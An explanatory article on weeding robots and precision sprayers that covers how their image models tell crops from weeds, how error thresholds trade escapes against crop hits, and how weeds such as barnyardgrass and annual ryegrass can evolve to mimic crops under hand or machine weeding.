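# How Crop-Recognition Robots Can Be Deceived by Look-Alike Plants and Altered Objects

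## How a weeding robot tells crops from weeds, and how it can be misled

A weeding robot is a farm machine that finds weeds with cameras and kills them individually, with herbicide, a laser or a blade, while leaving the crop standing. A precision sprayer does the same from a wide boom, opening only the nozzles that pass over weeds. Both use less herbicide than a conventional sprayer, which wets the whole field, and some robots use none. They depend on an image model, a program that engineers train on labelled photographs to sort new ones into categories such as "crop" and "weed". The machine may miss a weed that looks enough like the crop, or kill a crop plant that looks unusual.

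Such machines are already in commercial use. John Deere launched its See & Spray sprayer in 2021, and John Deere (2025) reported that it covered more than five million acres in the 2025 season. Adoption grew again in 2026, according to *Inside John Deere's tech innovation strategy* (Daily, 2026). In January, John Deere (2026) announced a second generation for the 2027 model year, which adds wheat, barley and canola to the original corn, soybeans and cotton. By October, the crops listed in AgriNews' *Deere highlights updated sprayer technology* (2026) also included sugar beets and edible beans.

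Carbon Robotics, a Seattle company, sells the LaserWeeder, which kills weeds with lasers. The machine is popular in high-value crops, but its economics have slowed adoption in row crops, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *Large Plant Model Allows LaserWeeder Operators to Update Targets*. Carbon Robotics passed $100 million in annual revenue in the year to January 2026, but in October it laid off staff in several departments, Schlosser (2026) reported in *Seattle ag-tech startup Carbon Robotics reduces workforce, citing economic conditions*. That same month, Aigen, a startup in Redmond, Washington, was taking on new crops and customers for its solar-powered weeding robots, which it trains with AI-generated weeds (Schlosser, *Data farmers*, 2026).

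### From photograph to spray, laser or blade

*Sensing and Perception in Robotic Weeding* (Shamshiri, Kaviani Rad and colleagues, 2024) divides a robot's work into sensing, thinking and acting. A fast sprayer such as See & Spray has to do all three almost at once. Its cameras scan more than 2,500 square feet a second while it travels at up to 15 miles per hour, so a 3-inch pigweed seedling in a row of soybeans passes under the boom in well under a second.

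The photograph goes to the image model. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Deep learning–based approaches for weed detection in crops*, sort the models in use into three families:

- A classifier assigns a whole image, or a patch of one, to a single class. It gives no position within the patch.
- A detector finds each object in the image, draws a box around it and gives the box a class. Some detectors are light enough to run in real time on a small onboard computer.
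- A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, and so traces the outline of the leaves. That helps most where a weed grows against a crop plant or partly underneath it.

Models of either family give each class a confidence score between 0 and 1. The pigweed might get 0.93 for "weed" and 0.07 for "crop". The machine acts if the weed score is above a set threshold. These scores may not match the true probabilities. If only 80 of every 100 plants with a weed score of 0.93 are weeds, the model is overconfident, and a threshold that seems cautious will let the machine act on more crop plants than expected.

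Once the score clears the threshold, software converts the plant's position in the image into a position on the ground and times the tool to meet it. The precision needed depends on the tool. Mechanical weeding needs accuracy of about a centimetre or better, while spraying tolerates moderate positioning errors, according to *A Review of Robotic Weeding Modalities for Site-Specific Weed Management* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026). Lasers can work very close to the crop. Rutgers University's *Blast Them* describes 2024 field trials of the LaserWeeder in which weeds grew half a centimetre from crop seedlings and the researchers saw no laser damage to the crop. A machine that recognises a weed correctly can still miss it because of poor aim, which has nothing to do with the plant's appearance.

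### Two errors and the price of each

An escape is a weed the machine leaves untreated, and a crop hit is a crop plant it treats as a weed. For a given model, raising the threshold reduces crop hits but increases escapes.

Manufacturers let the operator make this choice. The ONE SMART SPRAY system, a joint venture of Bosch and BASF, has settings named "Efficacy", "Balanced" and "Savings". Kansas State University's *Site-Specific Weed Management and Targeted Sprayers* says that "Efficacy" allows some false positives, while "Savings" allows none but is more likely to miss weeds. See & Spray has five settings. Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues report in *Optimizing John Deere See & Spray™* that a 3-inch pigweed has a 70% chance of being treated at the lowest sensitivity, 82% at the medium one and 95% at the highest. At the lowest setting, then, roughly three in ten of these weeds go untreated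 even though they don't resemble soybean.

Those escapes can increase weed numbers in later years. In a three-year soybean trial of See & Spray, *Weed population impacts using targeted herbicide applications* found that weed density at the lowest sensitivity rose from 867 plants per hectare to 2,870 in the second year and 11,300 in the third. The likely cause was Palmer amaranth, a pigweed that produces a great deal of seed and resists several herbicides. At the highest sensitivity, the amount of weed seed in the soil did not grow. Soybean Research & Information Network's *Targeted spray technology tradeoffs and patterns* notes that escapes may not matter where many herbicides control the weed, but that farmers may tolerate fewer of them where resistant weeds are present.

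The loss from hitting a crop plant varies even more, mostly with the tool. The soybeans in the three-year trial were resistant to glyphosate and glufosinate, two of the herbicides in the tank, so spraying a soybean plant by mistake would mainly have wasted herbicide. A laser or a hoe aimed at the same plant would probably kill it.

These two costs fix where the threshold ought to sit. Let p be the probability that a plant is a weed, H the cost of a crop hit and E the cost of an escape. Treating the plant costs (1 − p) × H on average, because the harm comes only if it was crop. Sparing it costs p × E. Treating is the cheaper choice when

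p > H / (H + E).

Suppose a crop hit costs nine times as much as an escape. The threshold for treatment is then 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. If a plant's weed probability is 0.95, treating it has an expected cost of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 and sparing it costs 0.95, so the machine should treat it. At 0.89, treating costs 0.99 and sparing costs 0.89, so the machine should spare it. A weed whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.89 therefore escapes, although the model still rates it about eight times likelier to be a weed than a crop. A test that only counted correct labels would record this plant as a success, because the model never labelled it a crop.

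The nine-to-one ratio is an illustration, and it leaves out the cost of the herbicide or laser time used for each treatment. If an escape and a crop hit cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If an escape costs three times as much as a crop hit, which is conceivable for a resistant weed among herbicide-tolerant soybeans, the threshold falls to 0.25, and the machine should treat even some plants that are more likely crop than weed. A look-alike weed would then have to be very convincing to avoid treatment, but crop hits would be easier to provoke because a crop plant would need only a modest weed score to be treated.

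### Recognising the weed or recognising the crop

What a weed must look like in order to escape depends on which plant the engineers trained the model to find.

One type of weeding robot recognises weeds and treats only the plants it recognises. Zhao and Wang point out that a detector can find only the weed species in its training data, and that such models generalise poorly to new regions and seasons. The robot may fail to confidently detect a new species, or a known one at an unusual stage of growth, and so leave it untreated even if it looks nothing like the crop.

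Larger collections of photographs shrink this gap. Carbon Robotics trained the LaserWeeder's current model on 150 million labelled plants. If the machine performs badly in a particular field, an operator can add two or three images from a tablet and change its behaviour within minutes, but those images won't include weeds that the machine misses and nobody notices.

The alternative design recognises the crop and treats every other green object as a weed. Versions of it predate the current generation of image models. Shamshiri and colleagues list several cultivators, including the Robovator, the Garford and the Steketee IC, that locate the pattern of crop rows and remove whatever grows near the individual crop plants, without identifying the weeds. With this design, engineers do not have to photograph every weed species. Jin and Han (2025), in *Detection of weeds in vegetables using image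 classification neural networks*, give that as their reason for adopting it, because more than 1,400 weed species grow in vegetable fields and their model has to learn only one vegetable.

Jin and Han worked from 600 photographs of bok choy, a leafy cabbage, which they took in fields near Nanjing from about 60 centimetres above the ground. Their method runs as follows:

1. Software cuts each photograph into 48 square cells, six rows of eight. On a real machine the cell would match the patch of ground that one weeding tool can cover.
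2. A classifier labels each cell "vegetable" or "background". A cell with any bok choy in it counts as vegetable, even if weeds share it. There is no class called "weed".
3. In the background cells, a colour rule looks for green. It discards any pixel whose green value is lower than its red or blue value, and keeps the rest as plant if −19R + 24G − 2B exceeds 862. A filter then removes small specks.
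4. A background cell that still contains green counts as weed. One without green counts as soil.

The three standard networks tried as the classifier labelled between 95.6% and 96.7% of the test cells correctly. One of them, ResNet, mistook 11 of 600 background cells for vegetable and 30 of 600 vegetable cells for background. Any weeds in those 11 cells would escape. Most of the 30 would be crop hits, because bok choy is green and the colour rule would classify it as weed.

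Jin and Han judged ResNet the best choice on accuracy and speed together. The ranking changes if the more harmful kind of error counts nine times as much as the other. With every error counted in full, ResNet's weighted total is 11 + 30 × 9 = 281. EfficientNet, a slower network, made almost the same number of errors, but its total is 28 + 12 × 9 = 136. Jin and Han would probably object that this overstates the damage, since the cells that were hard to classify often contained only a sliver of leaf, and treating such a cell does the plant little harm. That seems fair, but it is based only on photographs, because they ran the method on stored images and never used it on a machine weeding a field. They also assigned cells to the training and test sets at random, so neighbouring pieces of one photograph could land in both, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is.

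A weed does have to resemble the crop to escape treatment under this design, but perhaps not closely. If the machine treats only when the probability of weed exceeds 0.9, a weed is safe once its probability of being crop reaches 0.1. A weed can also escape because of where it grows. Jin and Han count every mixed cell as vegetable, so a weed that shares a cell with bok choy survives whatever it looks like. They suggest using smaller cells and extra camera angles to address this.

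A robot that removes only the plants it recognises as weeds leaves unfamiliar plants alone, whereas one that removes everything it doesn't recognise as the crop destroys them, including crop plants with damaged or discoloured leaves. To make the first kind destroy the crop, someone would have to make crop plants look like known weeds, while for the second kind they would only have to make the plants look unlike the crop.

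### Where a misleading appearance comes from

A plant or object can look like something it is not because a person altered it, because weeding selected for that appearance, or because field conditions vary. The distinction matters for countermeasures because a person can adapt to a software update within days, while a weed population needs generations. Field variation, such as dust on a lens, does not change in response to the update.

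An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong. The change can be too slight for a person to notice, like the small pixel changes that defeat weed and leaf classifiers, or plainly visible, like an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern confined to one area of the scene. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate which change will move the score most, while in a black-box attack, the attacker lacks them and must work from the outside, for example by trying changes and watching the output. Either way, the attacker can deliberately push the score toward the threshold, and in the nine-to-one example a shift of 0.06 is enough to cross it.

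Weeds can evolve to look like a crop without anyone intending to deceive the robot. If weeds vary in appearance, if they inherit the differences, and if the ones that look most like the crop survive weeding and set seed, then later generations will look more like the crop. Biologists call this crop mimicry, or Vavilovian mimicry after the botanist Nikolai Vavilov, and the standard example is barnyardgrass that came to resemble rice under hand weeding. They call the imitated species the model, the imitating species the mimic, and the deceived observer the dupe. The dupe used to be a person with a hoe, but may now be a camera and a classifier. Because "model" can also mean the image model, "imitated crop" is a clearer term for the imitated species.

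The three-year soybean trial showed that weeds which escape a camera-guided sprayer can multiply quickly, but it only counted plants and did not measure whether later ones looked different. There is also reason to doubt that the weeds would evolve to look like soybean. Avent and colleagues explain that the lowest sensitivity setting misses small weeds, so selection at that setting might favour seedlings that emerge late or stay small.

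Ordinary changes in light, crop growth stage, weed density and leaf overlap can cause a robot to miss or misclassify plants, according to Zhao and Wang, with small weeds most at risk. Weed detectors that fail in unfamiliar fields do so because the images there differ from those in their training set, a problem engineers call distribution shift. Dust and leaves can also block a camera's view. John Deere moved the cameras to the front of its 2027 sprayers to keep dust out of the images. In Kansas State University's 2023 trials, the leaves of taller corn closed over the gaps between the rows, and the ONE SMART SPRAY sprayer reverted to spraying everything where it no longer had a clear view of the ground. Savings averaged $17.41 an acre in that corn and $50 in soybeans, which also had fewer weeds.

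## Barnyardgrass that came to resemble rice under hand weeding

Barnyardgrass (*Echinochloa crus-galli*) is among the most damaging weeds of rice. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports that competition from barnyardgrasses can cut the crop's grain yield by as much as 50–70%. Asian farmers traditionally planted and weeded their paddies by hand, and some of the barnyardgrass there now looks so much like young rice that farmers struggle to tell them apart.

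### How the paddy form differs from its relatives

Barnyardgrass grows side shoots, called tillers, from its base. On dry farmland, the tillers usually splay outwards or lie along the ground, the stem joints are crooked, the leaves hang loosely and the stem base is red or purple. In the paddies, the plant shares four features with rice. According to Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019), its tillers stand at a small angle to one another, its stem joints are straight, its leaves are compact and its stem base is green.

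Barnyardgrass looks most like rice as a seedling, which is also when the likeness helps it most, because farmers tend to weed while the rice is young and easily smothered. A plant that passes for rice in its first few weeks may therefore survive to set seed, even though anyone could recognise it by its seed heads once it flowers. Botanists rely on the seed heads to tell the species apart, and the identification key in *Taxonomy of the weed species of the genus Echinochloa* (Hoste and Verloove, 2022) consists mostly of details of the spikelets, the small units that make up the head.

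### Vavilov and the weed that became a crop

Nikolai Vavilov (1887–1943), a Soviet plant geneticist, came to the idea of crop mimicry while looking for the origins of crops. McElroy recounts in *Vavilovian Mimicry* (2014) that Vavilov found the greatest variety of rye in Afghanistan, Georgia, Turkey and Iran, where it grew as a weed among wheat and barley. Its Turkish name means "the plant that torments the wheat and barley". Vavilov concluded that rye had spread with those crops as a contaminant, and had outgrown them where winters were cold and soil was poor, until people began to harvest it as a crop.

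In McElroy's account of the first step, early farmers could not risk pulling up wheat by mistake, so rye plants that looked like wheat survived. This is plausible but hard to check, because the weeding practices that shaped rye are lost. Vavilov also described Afghan farmers who waited until the rye stood above the wheat and then mowed off its heads, so mature rye was evidently still easy to tell from wheat there. Barnyardgrass is a better test case because its rice-like and ordinary forms both survive, and researchers can grow them side by side.

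### The genomes of 328 plants

Ye, Fan and colleagues published that comparison in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* in September 2019. Longjiang Fan, who led the work at Zhejiang University, describes the preparation in *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*. In 2017 the laboratory grew more than 800 samples of Chinese barnyardgrass in one experimental paddy, with three replicates of each, and recorded how the plants looked. It did the same in 2018 with about 250 of them. Plants that still differ when grown in the same field probably differ by inheritance, whereas plants seen only where they grew wild might differ because of soil or water.

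The researchers sequenced the genomes of 328 barnyardgrass plants from the Yangtze River basin, a major rice region. They sorted the plants into mimetic, non-mimetic and mixed groups, then looked for traces of selection.

The mimetic barnyardgrass had less genetic diversity than the non-mimetic barnyardgrass and had passed through a bottleneck, a period in which relatively few plants left descendants. Repeated weeding that spared only the rice-like plants would have this effect.

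Other traces were confined to particular stretches of the genome. When a useful gene variant spreads quickly, the DNA on either side of it spreads too, so that stretch becomes unusually uniform. The researchers found stretches where the two groups differed sharply and the pattern pointed to selection. Several of these held genes that affect plant architecture, according to *Weed genomics* (2023), a review by Huang, Wu and colleagues, including Fan. One was *LAZY1*, which controls the angle of the tillers. Early rice growers had unknowingly selected on the same gene when they domesticated rice.

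The two groups are estimated to have split a little over 1,000 years ago, around the Song dynasty, when China's economic centre was moving from the Yellow River to the Yangtze, the population was growing fast and rice was replacing wheat as the staple. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight*, a quick-maturing variety, Champa rice, also reached the Yangtze basin in this period and allowed two harvests a year. Farmers may well have weeded harder under these conditions, but this is an inference from the history, and the genomes contain no direct evidence of it.

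One sentence in Zhejiang University's summary dates the origin of the *non-mimetic* group to this period, which is almost certainly a mistake. The mimetic group went through the bottleneck, and Washington University, whose biologist Kenneth Olsen worked on the study, dates the mimetic form to the Song dynasty.

### Was hand weeding the cause?

Researchers can tell from genomes that certain variants spread faster than chance would explain, and roughly when, but not what killed the plants that lacked those variants.

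The main difficulty is that the rice-like plants grow in flooded paddies, which differ from dry fields in much more than weeding. When Wu and colleagues compared a variety of barnyardgrass common in paddies with one found mostly on dry land, the genomic regions that differed most included genes for flowering time, response to water and nitrogen uptake. A small population that colonised the paddies and adapted to standing water could have lost diversity without any weeding. Upright tillers might also help a plant reach the light among closely planted rice.

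The thousand-year date is uncertain. Wu and colleagues included the same 328 genomes in a worldwide set of 737 and found that the paddy variety's population had been constrained since about 400 years ago. In their reconstruction, the lineages of the paddy and dry-land varieties were already separate 183,000 years ago, long before farming began. These results don't necessarily conflict with the 2019 study, which grouped the plants by appearance rather than by variety. But the thousand-year date should probably carry less weight than the evidence of selection on genes for plant shape.

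Hand weeding may not explain every rice-like barnyardgrass. The variety *oryzoides*, which also grows in paddies, has the small tiller angle typical of rice mimics. But Huang and colleagues judge it to be an abandoned crop, partly because it has large grains that stay on the plant when ripe, as crops do. Its upright growth could date from when it was cultivated.

At least two species, *E. crus-galli* and *E. oryzicola*, mimic rice. They may not have evolved this mimicry independently, because Wu and colleagues found that genes have moved from *E. oryzicola* into the paddy variety of *E. crus-galli*. Independent evolution would strengthen the case for a common cause such as weeding.

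Some evidence from outside the genomes favours hand weeding. Common barnyardgrass is a major weed in the United States, but the rice-like form has never become widespread in the southern Mississippi valley, the main American rice region. Olsen suspects that this is because American growers rely on machinery instead of people who pull out the plants that stand out. Washington University presents this as speculation, and the two regions differ in other ways too. Still, weeding explains why the weed matches rice in colour as well as posture, and why it does so best at the age when people weed, which adaptation to water does not. Weeding seems the most likely main cause. A direct test would be to hand-weed some mixed plots for many generations, thin others at random and compare the survivors.

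### How quickly a look-alike can take over

Suppose that 1 barnyardgrass seedling in 10,000 looks like rice and that all its offspring do too. Weeders miss 50% of the look-alikes and 5% of the other seedlings, and every survivor leaves the same number of seeds.

From 10,000 seedlings, weeding leaves on average 0.5 look-alikes and about 500 others. The odds of picking a look-alike have gone from about 1 to 10,000 to about 1 to 1,000. In general,

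new odds = old odds × (survival of look-alikes / survival of others).

The ratio here is 0.50 / 0.05 = 10, so the odds rise tenfold each generation.

| Generations of weeding | Look-alikes among seedlings | Seedlings that survive the next weeding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 27.5% |
| 5 | 91% | 46% |

After four generations, look-alikes make up half the population. A farmer who judged the weeding by how many weeds were left would notice almost nothing until the fourth weeding, when nearly one seedling in ten is already a look-alike.

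Real weeders probably did not give look-alikes a tenfold advantage, but they weeded for centuries. If 5.5% of look-alikes survived, compared with 5% of the other plants (a 1.1-fold advantage), look-alikes would make up half the population after about 97 generations, or 97 years at one generation a year.

The calculation leaves out several things that would slow the change:

- Weed seed can lie dormant in the soil for years. If half of the next season's seedlings came from old seed, in which look-alikes were still 1 in 10,000, their share would rise about 5.5-fold in the first generation instead of tenfold.
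- Looking like rice may carry a cost. If look-alikes set 20% fewer seeds, the ratio falls from 10 to 8 and their share after four generations is 29%. McElroy notes that one rice mimic does poorly outside the paddies, where seasonal drought can limit it, but Fan lists the cost of mimicry among the questions still open.
- Crossing with ordinary plants can break up a resemblance that depends on several genes. Barnyardgrass usually fertilises itself, according to Hoste and Verloove, which makes true-breeding offspring a fair first approximation. Wu and colleagues did find frequent gene flow between varieties, though.

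A real seedling could also resemble rice only partly, which the example leaves out. One with upright tillers and a red base could fool a hurried weeder but not a careful one.

### Seeds that passed for flax

Crop mimicry can evolve even when weeds are not sorted by sight. False flax (*Camelina sativa*), a weed of flax fields, resembles flax in appearance, ripening time and seed size, according to *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science*. Growers cleaned their flax seed by winnowing, which uses moving air to separate seeds from chaff and from one another. They discarded false flax seeds that flew farther or less far than the flax seeds, and sowed the rest with the flax the next year. Over generations, the two kinds of seed became nearly impossible to separate by winnowing.

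Such a weed "needs only to fool a machine or winnowing process", as the crop scientist Jack Harlan put it in a passage that McElroy quotes. A winnowing machine sorts seeds only by the properties that affect their flight, so a seed of the wrong colour would pass. Winnowing therefore cannot explain why the whole plant resembles flax. That resemblance would require some other form of selection, such as weeding.

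Common vetch, a weed of lentil fields, apparently needed a change in only one gene to produce seeds that passed for lentils. Vetch seeds are normally rounded, but growers found a vetch with flat seeds that they could not sort from the crop. Followers of Trofim Lysenko, who campaigned against genetics, claimed that lentil had turned into vetch. In 1959 the botanist D. G. Rowlands reported that the flat-seeded plant would not cross with lentil at all. It did cross with ordinary vetch, and the second generation had three round-seeded plants for every flat-seeded one. Geneticists expect that ratio when a single gene controls a trait and the flat form is recessive, meaning that a plant needs two copies of the variant to show it.

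If people and winnowing machines can both select for mimics, an image classifier might too. The weed-management network GROW considers this possibility in *Weed Look-Alikes Could Pose Threat to Camera-Based Weed Detection*.

### Whether this is true mimicry

Biologists disagree about whether these cases belong with classic examples of mimicry, such as harmless insects that resemble wasps. The botanist Delbert Wiens argued that weeds turned crops, such as rye, are not mimics, because mimicry should result from natural selection and these plants were selected by people or their machines. Georges Pasteur, who reviewed the types of mimicry in 1982, replied that the selection was involuntary. Farmers did not want weeds that were harder to recognise, but their only alternative to producing them was to leave the weeds in the field. Pasteur saw no difference between this and natural selection. He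 added that people had been weeding by hand since the Neolithic, long before they had machines.

Pasteur's argument seems stronger, because a bird that eats the insects it recognises and a farmer who pulls the weeds he recognises both leave the unrecognised ones to reproduce, whatever their intent.

McElroy would extend the term "mimicry" much further, to cover herbicide resistance. On this view, the herbicide counts as the dupe, and a resistant weed mimics the crop's biochemistry even if it looks nothing like the crop. McElroy also proposes a definition that would cover nearly every adaptation of weeds to farming. A pigweed that escaped a camera-guided sprayer by staying small would then count as a mimic, even though it resembled no crop. A narrower definition, which requires that the weed survive because it resembles the crop, excludes such cases.

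Weedy rice, which infests rice fields and looks like the crop as a seedling, is a doubtful case even under the narrower definition. Huang and colleagues describe it as mimicking rice, but most of it descends from cultivated rice that went wild, so it inherited the crop's appearance rather than acquiring it as barnyardgrass did.

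## Ryegrass selected by an image classifier to resemble wheat

Annual ryegrass (*Lolium rigidum*) is the most common weed across the cropping region of southern Australia. Wheat is also a grass, so the seedlings of the two plants have few obvious differences for a camera to detect. Guy Coleman, then a doctoral student at the University of Sydney, used ryegrass and wheat to test whether a weed can evolve to fool an image classifier, as barnyardgrass seems to have evolved to fool people.

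### Why a camera might select for mimics

Coleman and colleagues argued in 2023 that image-based weeding could select for weeds that mimic crops, as hand weeding did in rice. The most common algorithms examine leaf shape, colour and texture, which GROW points out are the features people use too. A ryegrass seedling with unusually wheat-like leaves should therefore be more likely to escape than its neighbours, and its offspring should inherit some of the likeness. Duke and Sosnoskie also warn of mimicry in a 2026 review.

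The argument assumes that a machine's misses have much to do with how the plant looks, which evidence from hand weeding cannot establish. If most weeds escape because a leaf covers them or the laser is badly aimed, the survivors and their offspring will look like the average weed. Coleman (2024) provides some support for the assumption in *Opportunities and constraints for image-based weed recognition in large-scale production systems*, the thesis that came out of this work. In one chapter, he tested detectors on plants at several growth stages and found significant confusion between classes that look alike.

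The weeds a machine selects for also depend on its design. In *Laser Weeding* (2024), an episode of the podcast War Against Weeds, Thierry Besançon of Rutgers University explains that the LaserWeeder's makers have a large database of pictures of crops at different growth stages, and that the machine treats everything else as a weed. Lynn Sosnoskie of Cornell University, who tested the machine with him, adds that there is a further layer for the weeds and that the company doesn't disclose the details. If the machine does rely mainly on recognizing the crop, it directly selects for weeds that resemble the crop. A machine that spares every plant it can't identify might instead select for weeds that don't resemble any particular plant.

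### Two generations in a greenhouse

Coleman's team trained a classifier to distinguish wheat from annual ryegrass. They used it to select ryegrass plants in a greenhouse, crossed those plants, and observed how each population's physical traits changed. GROW described this work while it was still preliminary.

The thesis, added to the university's library in July 2024, reports that two generations of selection for wheat-like ryegrass produced heritable changes in the plants' form that made them mimic the crop more closely, with a heritability of 0.43. Coleman describes this as the first experimental demonstration of its kind.

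The thesis's abstract does not give the number of plants, name the traits that changed, or mention an unselected control line, all of which affect how strong the evidence is. If the plants were bred from only a few parents, their traits could have drifted in any direction by chance. A control line is needed because greenhouse conditions vary from one generation to the next. If the second winter were darker and all ryegrass grew taller and more upright, the selected plants would look more like wheat even without selection. Researchers could detect this only by comparing the plants with unselected ryegrass grown beside them.

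Using only two classes also makes the classifier easier to fool than it would be on a farm. Such a classifier usually divides its confidence between the two classes, so a plant that looks less like ryegrass gets a higher wheat score even if it doesn't look much like wheat. Selection on that score could have produced ryegrass that merely looks odd. The abstract describes a change towards mimicry, which suggests a real likeness, but judgements by people or a second model would be stronger evidence.

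### What a heritability of 0.43 predicts

Plant breeders predict the effect of selection with the breeder's equation:

R = h²S.

The selection differential, S, is the average of the selected parents minus the average of the whole population they came from. The response, R, is the average of the offspring minus that same population average. The heritability, h², is the proportion, from 0 to 1, of the variation among plants that parents reliably pass on to their offspring.

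On an invented scale, typical ryegrass scores 0 and typical wheat scores 100. If the selected parents average 10, then S is 10, and with a heritability of 0.43 their offspring should average about 4.3. The other 5.7 points are lost because they came from combinations of genes that crossing breaks up and from effects the parents could not pass on, such as a pot nearer the light or a photograph taken at an angle that made the plant look more like wheat.

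If the team selected equally hard again, the next generation would average about 8.6. At that pace, ryegrass would be halfway to wheat after about 12 generations. This is only a rough estimate because the equation predicts one generation at a time and selection tends to use up the inherited variation it depends on. A machine that withholds treatment whenever its classification is moderately uncertain would start to miss ryegrass much earlier than the halfway point.

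Researchers can estimate heritability in two main ways. They can compare relatives, for instance by measuring how closely offspring resemble their parents, and use the result to predict the response to selection. Or they can carry out the selection and divide the response by the selection differential, which gives what breeders call the realised heritability. Over two generations they would total the responses and the differentials first, so a total response of 8.6 points from a total differential of 20 would give 0.43. Realised heritability is the more direct evidence here because it is calculated from how far a population actually moved.

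The abstract does not specify which kind of heritability the 0.43 is. The wording fits a realised heritability, which a two-generation selection experiment would naturally produce, but the figure could equally have come from comparing parents with offspring. Either way, it shows substantial inheritance, but not that the ryegrass resembled wheat closely enough for a working machine to leave it standing.

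### From the greenhouse to a wheat field

Heritability depends on the population and its conditions. Suppose that in the greenhouse inherited differences account for 43 units of variation and everything else for 57. A field adds uneven soil, shade, insect damage and seedlings of different ages. If these double the non-inherited variation to 114 units, heritability falls from 0.43 to 43 / (43 + 114), or 0.27. Parents that score 10 points above average would then have offspring that score 2.7 points above it.

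The strength of selection could differ even more. In the field trials that Rutgers (2026) summarises, laser weeding cut weed biomass by more than 97% compared with untreated plots. Biomass is not a count of plants, but 3% is a reasonable survival rate for an illustration. At that rate, 30 of 1,000 ryegrass seedlings would survive. If resemblance to wheat follows a bell curve and the survivors are the 30 most wheat-like seedlings, they would average about 2.3 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the mean. With the greenhouse heritability, their offspring's average would shift by about one standard deviation in a single year. If instead only the 10 most wheat-like plants escaped because of their looks and the other 20 survived by luck, the survivors would average only about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, and their offspring's average would shift by about 0.4.

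Some of that luck may come from heritable traits other than mimicry. Rutgers notes that the laser works best on very small weeds, from the first seed leaves to the two-leaf stage, and Besançon saw it miss some weeds depending on their size. It also has no lasting effect on the soil, so it doesn't affect seedlings that emerge after the last pass. Weeds could therefore evolve to grow quickly past the vulnerable stage or to emerge late, and neither change would make them look like wheat.

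Pollen matters more for ryegrass than for barnyardgrass, which mostly fertilises itself. Annual ryegrass needs pollen from another plant, carried by the wind. In the greenhouse the researchers chose both parents, but in a field the father may be an ordinary ryegrass plant on the verge or on the farm next door. If half of the pollen comes from such plants, the response in the first generation is 3.2 points instead of 4.3. The loss grows as the field population becomes less like the plants outside, because their pollen carries genes for an appearance further from the field's average. If farmers selected equally hard every year, the population would stop changing at about 13 points, or at about 39 if a fifth of the pollen came from outside.

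Pollen from neighbouring farms slows the ryegrass's shift towards resembling wheat only while those farms weed by other means. If every farm in a district uses a sprayer with the same image model, the incoming pollen also comes from selected plants.

Buried seed slows adaptation for the first few generations here too, but not indefinitely, because mimics also leave seed in the soil. In *Genetic colouring could unlock robotic weeding* (King, 2024), Dana MacGregor, a plant geneticist at the British research institute Rothamsted, stresses that any plant that survives creates a seed bank, which spreads its traits quickly. A farmer who stopped using the camera might therefore keep finding mimics for several years.

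Looking like wheat may also make the weed reproduce less, although nobody seems to have measured this. A ryegrass plant with fewer, broader leaves might produce fewer shoots and less seed. Suppose half of the survivors score 16 points above average and the other half 4, so that S is 10. If the more wheat-like half produces only half as much seed and pollen, the parents' average, weighted by how much each contributes, drops to 8 and the response to 3.4. A loss of this size slows the change without reversing it. Herbicide resistance gives some reason not to count on such losses. *Fitness of Herbicide-Resistant Weeds* calls the expansion of farmland and the growing reliance on herbicides, taken together, the strongest selection pressure weeds have ever experienced, and resistance has evolved in more and more species.

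### Whether a mimic of one model fools another

Coleman used one classifier to select the ryegrass, but the farms of a region might use several, and models can disagree sharply about the same plants. *Weed detection to weed recognition* (Coleman, Bender and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of research, describes a study in strawberries in which a detector found every Carolina geranium, a broad-leaved weed, while the classifiers found only 21%. In another study, on broad-leaved seedlings in wheat, the classifiers did better than the detectors. Differences in the photographs and in how people labelled them explain some of this variation, so it can't be attributed to model design alone.

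These comparisons used ordinary weeds, not weeds that had evolved under one of the models. Whether an evolved mimic would also fool other models probably depends on how it fooled the first. Any camera system would have difficulty distinguishing wheat from ryegrass with the same leaf width, colour and posture. But if the ryegrass had instead evolved a trait that only one model associated with wheat, such as a leaf angle that happened to be common in that model's training photographs of wheat, another model might easily recognise it as a weed. Researchers could test this cheaply by photographing Coleman's selected plants alongside their unselected ancestors and running the images through models not used in the selection.

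### Law's case for the machine and Coleman's concern

Eugene Law, a weed ecologist at Ohio State University, thinks machines may be able to overcome mimicry, GROW reports. Part of his argument is that computers don't get tired, bored, hot or visually fatigued from looking at the same thing for hours, so they can do repetitive work like weeding with fewer errors. They can also use infrared or multispectral sensors to detect differences the human eye cannot see, although these sensors do not always help. Comont (2023), in *Weed detection for targeted weed management and control*, reports that multispectral images did not improve drone detection of flowering blackgrass in wheat.

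Coleman doubts that the technology will be "uniquely immune" to weeds evolving to avoid it. He is more concerned about scale, because cameras will work over much larger areas, and more often, than the hand weeding that probably produced the rice mimics.

Law is surely right that a tireless weeder leaves fewer weeds, but its steadiness could also make selection stronger. A tired person misses plants more or less at random, and these survivors weaken the selection, as the 20 lucky seedlings did above. A machine that runs the same model misses the same kind of plant all day. Fewer weeds would survive, but a larger share of them would survive because of how they look.

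More frequent weeding also increases the advantage of look-alikes. Besançon says that where rain brings up several flushes of weeds, a long-season crop may need several passes of the laser. In the barnyardgrass example, the laser missed 50% of look-alikes and 5% of other weeds, a tenfold advantage for look-alikes. At those rates, 12.5% of look-alikes and 0.0125% of other weeds would survive three passes, and the advantage would grow to 1,000 to 1. This assumes that each pass has an independent chance of missing a plant. If the model always misses certain plants and never misses the rest, further passes add little.

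Coleman's comparison is a forecast with respect to area, because camera-guided machines have not come close to the extent of hand weeding, which covered much of Asia's rice for centuries. *Precision Agriculture Digital Digest* (2026) reports that more than 150 Carbon Robotics machines are in operation. Sprayers cover far more ground. See & Spray covered five million acres in 2025, which would have held about two billion weeds at a sparse one per ten square metres. A look-alike that occurs once in a hundred million weeds would turn up about 20 times, and machines with the same model would tend to spare it each time. Two people weeding by hand would not necessarily overlook the same plants.

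### No reported case in the field

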